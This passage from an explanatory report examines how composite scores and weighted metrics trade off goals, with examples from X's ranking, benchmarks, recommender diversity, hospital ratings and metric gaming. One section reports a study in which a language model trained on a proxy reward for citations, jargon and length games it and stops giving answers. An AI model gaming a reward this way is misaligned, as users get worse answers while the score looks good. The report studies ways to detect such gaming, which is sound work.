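The boost puts the friend's post first but doesn't lower the provocative post's score. The provocative post would still outrank a calm post from a newspaper that doesn't follow the user back, even if the newspaper's post had the same predicted engagement as the friend's. The change should therefore help most when a user has many mutual followers who post things worth replying to, and do little for someone who mainly follows public figures.

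Bier's statement is better evidence for the reply explanation than the 65 or so replies in the study, because X can see its own predictions and run experiments on them. His claim about the size of the improvement is harder to assess, since he didn't say how X measured ragebait or over what period. X had also announced another change in July, which ranks people's replies higher in their friends' comment sections (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*).

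### Ranking by what users say they want

An earlier audit asked people about individual posts instead of general values. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

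The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation of each measure among the most recent tweets.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
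| Reader's opinion of their own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The audit suggests that users wanted the ranked feed's tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and wanted its political tweets less than the newest political ones. So the engagement score was a weak guide to what people said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets.

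These results are milder than a summary of the 2024 data might suggest. A feed can conflict with the values people rate highly in a questionnaire and still contain posts that they are, on balance, happy to see. Like the later study, the audit doesn't isolate the effects of individual weights. It compared Twitter's whole ranking system with no ranking, so we can't tell which weight caused the extra anger.

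#### The side effects

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20, with ties broken at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and had fewer tweets attacking political opponents.

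However, ranking by stated preference made the feed more pleasant partly by removing tweets from the other political side, and this removal accounted for nearly all of the fall in partisanship. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

Milli and colleagues contrast this with research by Agan and others on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group compared with ranking by engagement. They suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately as well as by reflex. If so, asking users to reflect won't remove the preference.

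When users had stated the same preference for two tweets, a tie-breaking rule put the one without hostility towards opponents first. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The rule is meant to promote civility, which the users' answers did not measure, so somebody has to decide to include that goal.

The third feed was a simulation with only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had chosen. A real platform could draw on many more, including polite posts from the other side that users might welcome. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's US users as a whole, and they saw the tweets in a survey. The audit can't show how their behaviour or producers' posts would change after months of ranking by stated preference.

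Platforms can use both engagement and stated preference to rank posts. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use them in ranking, and that this can improve user retention. Engagement still dominates ranking, and survey answers are harder to predict than clicks because there are far fewer of them.

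### X's labels for posts that fish for replies

A large weight on replies rewards authors who ask for them. Facebook faced the same problem and announced in December 2017 that it would demote posts that begged for likes, shares or comments. X could make such requests less effective by lowering the weight on replies for every post, but this would also demote posts that start real conversations.

In November 2026, X added code that, according to people who track its releases, labels posts that appear to push users to reply, share or click. X's AI model, Grok, assigns the labels as part of a spam check. If a post has the label for replies, the ranking leaves out its predicted replies, in effect setting that weight to zero for the post and keeping the others. The labels for shares and clicks work the same way.

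In the earlier example, the provocative post got 0.40 points from predicted replies. Without those points, its score would fall from 0.30 to −0.10. X places posts with negative totals below all the others, so the label would send this post to the bottom of the list.

The labels probably affect what users see, but X has not confirmed this. X added them on 19 November but left them switched off. In the early December release, the system looks up the labels for the top 200 candidate posts each time it builds a feed, which would waste computing power if nothing used them. However, the public code does not include the final switch that controls whether the ranking uses the labels.

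There is also no public data on whether the labels work. Their effect depends on how accurately Grok tells a plea for replies from an honest question, such as a doctor asking colleagues about an unusual case. If Grok mislabelled the doctor's post, it would lose all of its reply points. Users can also reword their requests until the label no longer appears, and an insulting post can attract hundreds of angry replies without asking for any. If the labels catch only explicit requests, the boost for friends' posts will have to counter most of the ragebait that Bier described.

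The December code also contains a blunter rule, which is switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than seven reposts for every 100 likes, or far more clicks on links than usual. X calls this signal "negativity", but people also repost flood warnings and appeals for missing children much more readily than they like them.

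## Measuring what a composite score gives up

Finding out what X's users lose requires measurements from outside the score, because the loss can't be worked out from X's published code. Some of these measurements use only results that a developer already has, while others require expert judgements or months of experiments on live users.

### Tracking the correlation with the goal

The most direct check is to compare the score with an independent measure of the goal during optimisation. A chatbot developer could sample answers at random before training and at several points during it, ask experts to rate them, and calculate the correlation between ratings and scores at each point. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises using the same reference each time. If the correlation weakens while the average score rises, the developer has less reason to trust the score.

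Ordinary training records can't replace a separate evaluation of the answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the standard charts look healthy whether or not the answers are improving, because they track only the reward and how far the model has moved from its starting point. Developers often skip the separate evaluation or run it only at the end.

The ratings stay independent only if nobody optimises for them. If they enter the training reward, they become another component, and the model can learn to produce whatever the raters like. Using the ratings to choose between versions causes a milder form of the same problem, because the winner's ratings will be partly luck, as on the AI leaderboard. Ratings that influence no decision would be pointless, so a sensible compromise is to choose a version with one batch of ratings and use another batch to estimate how good that version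 is.

An experiment on legal questions shows how this kind of monitoring can go wrong. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving a yes or no. The reward favoured answers longer than the 256-token limit, so many answers may have been cut off before their conclusion.

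The correlation between reward and correctness stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.02. A developer watching for a drop would not have seen one, but the near-zero correlation at the start was reason enough not to optimise that reward.

The average of the correctness measure also fell by only 0.065, even though the share of questions the model answered fell from 90% to 11%. The measure gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Before training, the model got 50% of the questions right and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it got 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of 0.035.

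Sahoo and Shenk also designed a separate warning score to detect answers that merely look lawyerly. It used the same three features as the reward, so training pushed it close to its maximum for nearly every answer, and it no longer distinguished good answers from bad. They conclude that a diagnostic must not share features with the score it monitors. They trained one model once, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

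A falling correlation can also be a false alarm. In the literary-prize example, stricter selection weakens the correlation between marks and quality but still picks better manuscripts. The developer should therefore also track the goal's average value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reserves its most serious category for cases where that average falls as optimisation continues.

Detecting small changes also takes a lot of data. In the CHASE simulation of documents rewritten for AI search, the correlation fell by an average of 0.068. Experts would have to rate about 1,700 documents at the start and another 1,700 at the end for a fall of that size to be twice its standard error.

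### Pareto fronts and hypervolume

A designer with several measurable objectives can plot every option and see which ones are on the Pareto front. This requires each option's result on each objective, but no weights. The front becomes less useful as objectives are added, though. *E Pluribus Unum* (Chia, Attanasio and colleagues, 2023) notes that the number of options that no other option dominates grows exponentially with the number of metrics. If two models' results are random and unrelated across metrics, the chance that one model dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two metrics but 1 in 512 with ten.

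Average scores on each objective can also hide whether the same outputs succeed on all of them. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evaluates whether coding agents' programs work and whether those programs resist attack. If 70% of an agent's programs work and 60% are secure, the share that both work and are secure could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Finding the actual share requires the results for each task.

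*Hypervolume* summarises a whole front in one number. With two objectives, it is the area of the region in which every point is matched or beaten by at least one option, measured from a reference point that stands for poor performance. Take the three recommendation models from earlier, with accuracy first and diversity second: A at (0.90, 0.20), B at (0.65, 0.50) and C at (0.40, 0.90). Measured from (0, 0):

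- C covers 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36.
- B adds (0.65 − 0.40) × 0.50 = 0.125.
- A adds (0.90 − 0.65) × 0.20 = 0.05.

The total is 0.535. A also covers part of B's area, so removing B would lower the total by 0.075, to 0.46. That is more than the 0.05 lost by removing A, even though B lies in a dent in the front that no weighted sum can reach.

These contributions depend on the reference point. If the designer sets it at (0.40, 0.20), the worst result on each objective, then A and C cover no area and B accounts for the entire hypervolume of 0.075.

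The scale of each objective matters as well. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a language model's *harness*, the program around the model, to improve accuracy, safety and token use together. The system's hypervolume was 0.481, compared with 0.362 for a similar system that optimised only accuracy. The token efficiency scale ran from 1 at 20 tokens per example down to 0 at 1,632 or more, and a result with zero efficiency adds no volume, however accurate it is.

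This scale penalised DSPy, an existing tool for improving prompts, which used an average of 2,229 tokens on the ability tests. Its hypervolume of 0.181 was the lowest of the outside systems. But when Mukherjee and Tanjim pooled all the systems and calculated the volume that each covered and no other did, DSPy came first with 0.0104, just ahead of their own system with 0.0098. A system can therefore have a low hypervolume and still offer a trade-off that no other system does.

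### Formulas for diversity

Diversity needs its own measure before it can go on a graph. Three common ones are:

- *Entropy*: H = −Σ p(g) × log₂ p(g), where p(g) is the share of the list on topic g. Higher values mean a more even spread of topics.
- *Mean pairwise similarity*: the sum of s(i, j) over all pairs of items in the list, divided by the number of pairs, where s(i, j) is the similarity of items i and j. Lower values mean more variety.
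- *Catalogue coverage*: the number of different items recommended to at least one user, divided by the number of items in the catalogue.

Suppose a site has 20 videos, five each on cooking, travel, music and sport, and four users who each see five videos. Two videos have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise. The site could show every user the same five videos, three on cooking, one on travel and one on music. Or it could show each user all five videos on a single topic, with a different topic for each user.

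| | Entropy of each list | Mean pairwise similarity | Catalogue coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixed list for everyone | 1.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A different single topic for each user | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mixed list scores better on entropy and similarity, and the single-topic lists score better on coverage. Coverage measures variety across the whole audience, so it can be perfect even when each person's list has no variety.

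Entropy depends on the topic labels. If the site relabelled its three cooking videos as baking, soup and grilling, the mixed list's entropy would rise to 2.32 without any change to the videos. Mean similarity requires a way to compare items, and the average can hide duplicates. Three copies each of two unrelated videos have a mean similarity of 0.40, the same as six different videos that are all moderately similar. Coverage requires a record of what every user saw, and a site can inflate it by showing each obscure video to one person.

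The chosen similarity measure may also miss the differences that matter. Yu and colleagues found that the distance between two harnesses' code was essentially uncorrelated with the difference in their results. Users also don't always want more variety. In EvalRS 2022, a contest for music recommenders that Chia and colleagues organised, the prize for the best new test went to one that checks whether a user's recommendations are as varied as that user's taste.

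### Testing other weightings

A weight-sensitivity test recalculates the ranking under other defensible weights. It needs only the component values for each option. For the three recommendation models, the choice switches from C to A as the accuracy weight rises past 0.583. A designer who is sure that accuracy deserves a weight of at least 0.7 can safely choose A. If she would accept any weight from 0.5 to 0.65, the weighted sum doesn't determine which model she should choose.

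Mukherjee and Tanjim ran a broader test after reviewers asked whether their system's lead depended on their scoring formula, which multiplies accuracy by safety and divides the product by the logarithm of the tokens used. They say they re-ranked 14 systems under five other scoring rules, but their results list four other kinds of rule, one of them with four different weights.

| Scoring rule | MoMHa's rank on synthetic tests | MoMHa's rank on real-world tests |
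|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, with accuracy weights of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 | 1 each time | 2 each time |
| Accuracy × safety, ignoring tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Safety measured separately for each task | 1 | 1 |
| Count based on Pareto dominance, with no weights | 1 | 3 |

MoMHa's lead on the synthetic tests looks solid. On the real-world tests, it lost first place under every weighted sum, so its first place there depends on the formula. The two systems that beat it on the Pareto count were variants of MoMHa, which suggests the general approach is good but leaves open which variant is best. Mukherjee and Tanjim report ranks only for their own system, so readers can't tell whether the other systems' ranks changed. They also tested only accuracy weights between 0.4 and 0.7.

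A test that varies only the weights can miss the effect of scaling. EvalRS 2022 rescaled each metric as

(score − baseline) / (best earlier entry − baseline)

before applying weights. Suppose the best earlier entry beat the baseline by 0.05 on accuracy and by 0.005 on fairness. With equal weights, a gain of 0.001 in fairness would then count as much as a gain of 0.01 in accuracy. If the best entry had instead gained 0.01 on fairness, the same fairness gain would count half as much. Chia and colleagues consider this the contest's main weakness, because it mixed up the scale of a metric with its importance.

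### Diverse benchmarks have less stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, tested AI benchmarks in a similar way. They measured how much a benchmark's tasks disagree about the order of the models, using

diversity = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m)),

where n is the number of tasks and m is the number of models. To get Σ, add up each model's ranks across the tasks, then add up the squared differences between those totals and their average. If three tasks put three models in the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, Σ is 18 and diversity is 0. If each model comes first once, second once and third once, every total is 6 and diversity is 1.

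They then looked for changes that should not affect the overall ranking but do. For seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks, they calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's expected score towards chance by the same proportion, so the order on that task stays the same, but the task has less influence on the average. An algorithm searched for the combination of these changes that would reorder the models most.

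| Benchmark | Task diversity | Pairs of models that swapped order | Largest move by one model, as a share of the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the benchmarks that average scores, task diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that swapped order and at 0.77 with the largest change in rank. These correlations seem to include two artificial benchmarks, one made of identical tasks and one of random scores, and including them would make the pattern look stronger.

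Eleven other benchmarks rank models by win rate, or how often a model beats another on a task. For these, the irrelevant change was adding more models, and the correlations with diversity were weaker, at 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt illustrate the effect of adding a model with an example of nine tasks, in which models 1 and 2 start with ten wins each. A fourth model is added that beats model 1 on three tasks and model 2 on none. Model 2 gains nine wins and model 1 gains six, so model 2 now leads by 19 to 16 (the paper prints 17 instead of 16), although no result between the original models has changed.

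The figures for averaged scores describe something close to a worst case. Adding random answers to a task has the same effect as lowering its weight, and the search could cut some weights to about a hundredth of others, which few people would call trivial. But even when every OpenLLM task kept at least half of its correct answers, one model could still move through 45% of the range. When tasks rank models differently, the overall order depends on how much each task counts, so a single ranking leaves out more. That doesn't mean benchmarks should use similar tasks. Those benchmarks are now old, but anyone can run the same calculations on newer ones with a free Python package, Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024).

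### Guardrails and the Bing bug

None of these measurements shows how people respond when a company changes its ranking. Measuring that requires a randomised experiment, and the result depends on which outcomes the company records. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives used both measures to judge the search engine's progress.

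People were searching again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and clicking on advertisements because these had become more useful than the results. Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting up the monthly total:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session).

Suppose someone normally has ten sessions a month with two queries each, for a total of 20 queries. If worse results lead to nine sessions with 2.5 queries each, the total rises to 22.5 even though the person comes back less often. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments.

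Companies also protect such outcomes with *guardrail metrics*, which must not get worse while a team tries to improve something else. Bing (2013) gave the example of testing whether adding links to advertisements would raise revenue per user without harming key measures of engagement. Revenue went up, but user measures got worse.

A guardrail offers little protection if the experiment is too small. Suppose a change really lowers return visits by 0.5% and the estimate has a standard error of 0.5%. The usual significance test will detect the fall only about one time in six, and a team that takes "no significant fall" to mean "no fall" will launch the change. It is safer to launch only if the data rule out any fall larger than a margin set in advance.

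### Long-run experiments and the choice of proxy

Most experiments end long before a company can see whether users stay. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that effects rarely change from good to bad, or the reverse, as an experiment goes on. In 200 tests at Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months of data 95% of the time.

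*PROXIMA* (2026) cites a lower figure from the same Netflix study, a precision of 79% for launch decisions. About a fifth of the changes that looked worth launching after two weeks would therefore not have passed on the later data. The overall agreement is probably higher because most changes have no clear benefit and fail on both sets of data.

The exceptions are especially relevant to composite scores, because several involve the quality of content, which engagement measures poorly. Sigerson and colleagues give these examples:

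| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking | Views up by about 0.4% after one month | Less overall activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time down by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered after three months, then rose above the comparison group's |

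Companies tend to stop experiments early when the results are very bad, so the ones that run for months are not a fair sample. A long experiment can also mislead because it usually measures retention, and people may keep returning to a feed they wish they used less. An experiment on a small share of users also does not show how producers would respond if the company changed the ranking for everyone.

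Few companies can wait two years to make each decision, so they look for short-run proxies. The workshop found that the simplest proxy, the same metric measured early, is often hard to improve on. More elaborate proxies can go wrong when analysts build them from ordinary usage data. For example, people with a lot of free time may like more posts and also stay longer, but persuading others to like posts wouldn't necessarily make them stay. A 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, showed that estimates from such data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

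Past experiments are a better guide, but they can also mislead. If chance puts more active users in the group that gets a change, the proxy and the long-run outcome both rise, even if the change did nothing. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in two, then measuring the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. The best proxy also depends on the size of the experiment. Larger experiments can use noisier measures that are closer to the goal, a point Sigerson and colleagues draw from research that includes *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026).

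A proxy that worked in past experiments can fail once teams design products to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then starts sending a notification every seven days. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg describes similar cases from his work as a data scientist at Spotify. Teams raised a proxy by 20% and later found that the long-term metric had barely moved, though he gives no data. He recommends using several different proxies. He also says Spotify often keeps 10% of users on the old version for several weeks after a launch, which lets it check whether an early gain in the proxy leads to better retention later, such as at six weeks.

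## Alternatives to a fixed weighted sum

### Floors and self-adjusting weights

If a weighted sum gives up too much diversity, a designer can instead set a floor on diversity, discard the options below it and pick the most accurate of the rest. Among the three recommendation models, a floor of 0.45 rules out A, whose diversity is 0.20. B and C both pass, and B wins because its accuracy is 0.65 and C's is 0.40. A wide range of floors would select B, which no weighted sum can do.

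| Diversity floor | Models that pass | Model selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or less | A, B, C | A |
| Above 0.20, up to 0.50 | B, C | B |
| Above 0.50, up to 0.90 | C | C |
| Above 0.90 | None | None |

With two objectives, a designer can select any option on the Pareto front, even one in a dent, by setting a floor on one objective and maximising the other. For example, she can set the floor at the diversity of the option she wants and then maximise accuracy. A more accurate option that met the floor would dominate the one she wants, but nothing dominates an option on the front. Similarly, with a floor on privacy, an AI assistant's usefulness could not make up for leaking personal data. Guardrail metrics apply the same idea to product launches.

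The designer still has to justify the floor, and a small change to it can change the result considerably. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 replaces B with C and lowers accuracy by 0.25. Diversity above the floor also earns no credit, so a team that has reached 0.45 has no reason to increase it further.

Checking a floor is easy with three finished models, but a developer who is training a network can't list every network that training might produce. A common solution is to bring back a weight and let it adjust itself. For a diversity floor of 0.45, training maximises

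accuracy + μ × (diversity − 0.45),

where μ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. It starts at 0, and after each step the training program sets

new μ = max(0, μ + step size × (0.45 − diversity)).

The weight on diversity, μ, rises while diversity is below the required minimum and falls while it is above. If the Pareto front bulges outwards, μ can settle at a value where diversity just meets the minimum. That value is also the amount of accuracy lost for each extra unit of diversity the designer requires.

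If the front has a dent, μ may never settle. With the three models and a step size of 1, the method picks A until μ passes 0.71, then switches to C, whose diversity is high enough that μ falls and the method returns to A. In the long run it picks A nine times out of 14 and C the other five. Average diversity is exactly 0.45 and average accuracy is 0.72, which is better than B's 0.65. But A never meets the floor, so the method is no use to a designer who needs every list of recommendations to meet it.

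Moskovitz and colleagues tested multipliers on GPT-2. They set each reward's limit at the point beyond which a higher reward no longer meant better conversation, and the multipliers reduced a reward's weight once it reached that limit. This gave better results than fixed weights. The weakness of this method is that someone must first find the limits, which requires a measure of the goal that is separate from the rewards. In mathematics experiments by Yuan and colleagues, shifting weight towards whichever reward was lagging also beat fixed weights.

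### Combinations that limit offsetting

A designer who doesn't want a hard cut-off can choose a formula in which strength in one component only partly makes up for weakness in another. In the earlier example, an answer that leaks personal data scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.1 for privacy, and a careful answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The weights are 0.7 for usefulness and 0.3 for privacy.

| Formula | Answer that leaks data | Careful answer |
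|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Weighted geometric mean (usefulness^0.7 × privacy^0.3) | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum, with usefulness capped at 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The cap in the last row is a simple *saturating transform*, which reduces or removes the credit for raising a component that is already high. A logarithm reduces the credit gradually. The Human Development Index uses the logarithm of income per person, so a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as a rise from $20,000 to $40,000. Income above $75,000 adds nothing to the index.

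These formulas can also select options that a weighted sum can't. The minimum selects B from the three recommendation models, because B's lower score is 0.50, compared with 0.40 for C and 0.20 for A. The geometric mean selects B for any accuracy weight between about 0.55 and 0.74. The minimum can select any option on the front that has no zero scores, if the designer first divides each component by that option's score on it. The option's minimum is then 1, and another option could match that only by being at least as good on every component.

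The Generalised Gini Index is a compromise between the average and the minimum. It sorts an option's component scores and gives the largest weight to the lowest. With a weight of 0.8 on the lower score and 0.2 on the higher one, B gets 0.53, C gets 0.50 and A gets 0.34. According to Jeunen and colleagues, Spotify has used this index to balance the interests of listeners and artists.

The training experiments by Li and colleagues provide some evidence that it works to limit how far a high score on one measure can offset a low score on another. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers is a way of multiplying the two rewards, since a wrong answer earns nothing however short it is. For the larger model, this worked much better than adding them with equal weights.

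Each formula has a weakness. The minimum ignores everything except the worst component, so an option that scores 0.50 on both components ranks above one that scores 0.49 and 0.99. Measurement error also biases the minimum downward. If ten components all have a true value of 0.5 and their measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest reading will average about 0.35. The geometric mean is very sensitive near zero, where a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 in one of two equally weighted components counts as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 in the other. A cap works only if the designer knows how much of a component is enough.

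### Hospital stars and the safety rule

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, rates hospitals from one to five stars based on five groups of measures, including safety. Some hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety still received five stars. CMS (2026) calls this an "acute concern" and has changed the rating so that other strengths can't fully make up for poor safety.

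From 2026, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can't receive more than four stars. CMS (2025) also announced a stricter rule for later years, which takes one star from every hospital in that quarter. TechTarget reports that this rule will start in 2027 and that one-star hospitals will keep their star. The table shows the effect of each rule.

| Stars before the safety rule | Stars under the 2026 rule | Stars under the 2027 rule |
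|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 2026 rule gives a hospital with three or four stars no new reason to improve its safety, whereas the 2027 rule can lower the rating of any hospital with at least two stars. Both rules treat hospitals on either side of the cut-off differently, even though a hospital just above the lowest quarter for safety may be almost as unsafe as one just inside it. The cut-off is also relative, so a quarter of hospitals would still fall below it even if every hospital became safer. The cap applies only to hospitals with at least three safety measures. CMS has not said how many hospitals lost a star in 2026, and it is too early to tell whether the rule makes patients safer.

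### How many scores are enough?

An agency could also publish several scores instead of one. *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization* (Kabra, Karzand and colleagues, 2024) asks how few scores are enough to prevent unintended consequences. It cites PacifiCare, which began rewarding hospitals for certain procedures in 2003. Several measures outside the scheme then got worse.

They consider two requirements for a set of scores:

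- *Optimality*: if a hospital reaches a point on the Pareto front of the scores, it is also on the Pareto front of the underlying metrics.
- *Improvement*: if a change lowers none of the scores, it lowers none of the metrics.

When a hospital reaches the highest possible score on a weighted sum with positive weights, it cannot improve one metric without worsening another. But a higher score usually doesn't guarantee that no metric got worse. With equal weights, a hospital can gain three points on one metric, lose one point on another and still raise its score.

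How many scores an agency must publish to bring about improvement depends on how the metrics move together. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital's results for pneumonia deaths always improve by two points when its results for COVID-19 deaths improve by one, so publishing either metric is enough. In another, reducing excessive antibiotic use always makes the results for pneumonia deaths worse. The hospital can't improve both, so the agency has to publish both. Otherwise, a hospital could raise its published score at the expense of the unpublished metric.

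Allowing negative weights can reduce the number of scores needed, but better metrics can then lower a score. Kabra and colleagues give an example with four metrics in which the first and third always add up to the same total as the second and fourth. Four scores are necessary if better metrics must never lower a score, but three are enough without that rule. In the three-score version, a hospital that improves its third and fourth metrics by one point each, with the others unchanged, loses half a point on one of its scores, which would be hard to explain to the hospital.

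The paper proves that its designs for the improvement requirement use the fewest scores possible under one main condition. There must be at least one combination of results from which a hospital can move slightly in every direction that the relationships between the metrics allow. If only a few isolated combinations are possible, fewer scores may be enough.

Real metrics rarely have an exact relationship, which limits how much the theorem can help. If two death rates correlate at 0.95, some hospitals can still improve one while the other gets slightly worse, so the agency needs both scores. If every metric can vary independently, even slightly, the agency needs at least one score per metric. An agency willing to accept small losses could use one score for a group of closely related metrics, but it can't use the theorem to predict how large those losses might be. The theorem also assumes that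 a better metric value means better care, so it doesn't cover a hospital that improves its death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

### Learning the weights from a long-run outcome

A platform that keeps the weighted sum can at least stop guessing the weights. The method that Jeunen and colleagues tested on two short-video platforms has four steps:

1. Give millions of users weights drawn at random from around the current ones.
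2. Record an outcome for each user, such as whether they keep returning.
3. Estimate the average outcome for a new set of weights, counting most heavily the users whose random weights were close to it.
4. Subtract a margin for uncertainty, and choose the set of weights with the highest result.

The margin matters because the best-looking of many candidates is partly lucky, like the top manuscript in the literary prize. Jeunen and colleagues found that the usual formula made the margin too small when there was little data. In simulations, their correction reduced the number of users needed for a reliable margin by a factor of up to 60.

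The gains in live tests were small but real. On the second platform, time spent rose by 0.08% to 1.14%. User retention was too noisy for the researchers to learn the weights from it directly. Even with 4.5 million users, the estimates allowed for an increase of up to 300%, which no change to a ranking could produce. Instead, they used a metric that they had tuned on past experiments to detect changes in the company's long-term objective more reliably.

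This method puts another proxy between the weights and the goal, and the company still chooses which outcome the weights should serve. A platform that chooses growth may give more weight to whatever keeps people watching, including people who wish they watched less. Two-week tests also can't show how producers will respond once they work out what the new weights reward. The method also requires a platform large enough to give millions of users settings that may be worse than the current ones.

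### Letting users set the weights

Users could decide what they should value, instead of a company deciding for them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the study that compared X's feed with users' values, tested this idea. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of the same 19 values. Each value had a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranked posts by the weighted sum of their scores.

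In the first experiment, 141 X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of feeds made from posts that X had selected for them. One feed kept X's order and the other ranked the posts by a single value that the participant held strongly. Participants correctly identified the value-based feed 76.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy ranged from 47.1% for avoiding upsetting other people to 100% for dominance, though only four participants were tested on dominance.

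In the second experiment, 250 users set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could change up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. People who changed only one slider recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people who changed more than one. The researchers made that comparison after seeing the data. Their planned test, which looked for a steady decline in recognition as people changed more sliders, found no significant effect.

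Participants with more sliders did not report a significantly heavier workload. Some complained that they could not change enough sliders, and others that there were too many options. The 47 people who could use all 19 sliders mostly chose weights that matched their questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. The order of posts in their new feeds was almost uncorrelated with X's order (a rank correlation of 0.06).

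The experiments show that people can recognise the effect of their choices, but not that they prefer the result or would keep using it. The researchers paid participants and gave a bonus to those who recognised all four feeds, so ordinary users might make less effort. The platform would still choose the list of values, the model that scores posts, and the default weights for anyone who left the sliders alone. In these experiments, X's own ranking had already determined which posts were available.

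A score with user-set weights is still a fixed weighted sum and has the same limitations. For example, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that a user can't limit a preference for posts about caring to posts on politics. They suggest letting users describe what they want in words, or combine values with "and" and "or".

### Making a score harder to game

Better weights don't stop people from gaming the components. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses several ways to make gaming harder and the drawbacks of each. The paper relies mostly on examples.

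*Secrecy* works when people understand the goal but don't know how the designer will measure it. Students who know the subject of an exam but not its questions have to study the whole subject. In the experiment with smartphone owners in Kenya, however, publishing the formula did much less damage to the manipulation-robust rule than to the standard one, so a better formula can achieve much of what secrecy does. People can also work out a secret formula by seeing who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore considers secrecy most useful for measures that the designer uses once and then replaces, like exam questions.

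*After-the-fact specification* means choosing the metrics or weights after people have acted. A university could announce ten possible measures of teaching and later drop any that lecturers appear to have gamed. Whoever makes the choice may use it to favour friends or justify a decision they have already made. To reduce this risk, Manheim suggests explaining the process in advance, limiting the choice to parts of an agreed formula and giving the decision to an uninvolved third party. People also wait longer to learn how they did, which weakens the incentive.

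*Randomisation* leaves some of the weights to chance. Manheim argues that this makes gaming less rewarding, but that may be true only for people who dislike risk. Suppose a coin toss decides, after people have acted, which of two components will count. Each then has an expected weight of 0.5. In the simple model where effort equals weight divided by cost, people who care only about their average reward will game both components exactly as much as if each had a fixed weight of 0.5. Randomisation does save work, because the designer has to measure only one component. But two people with identical records can get different results, which will seem unfair to whoever loses.

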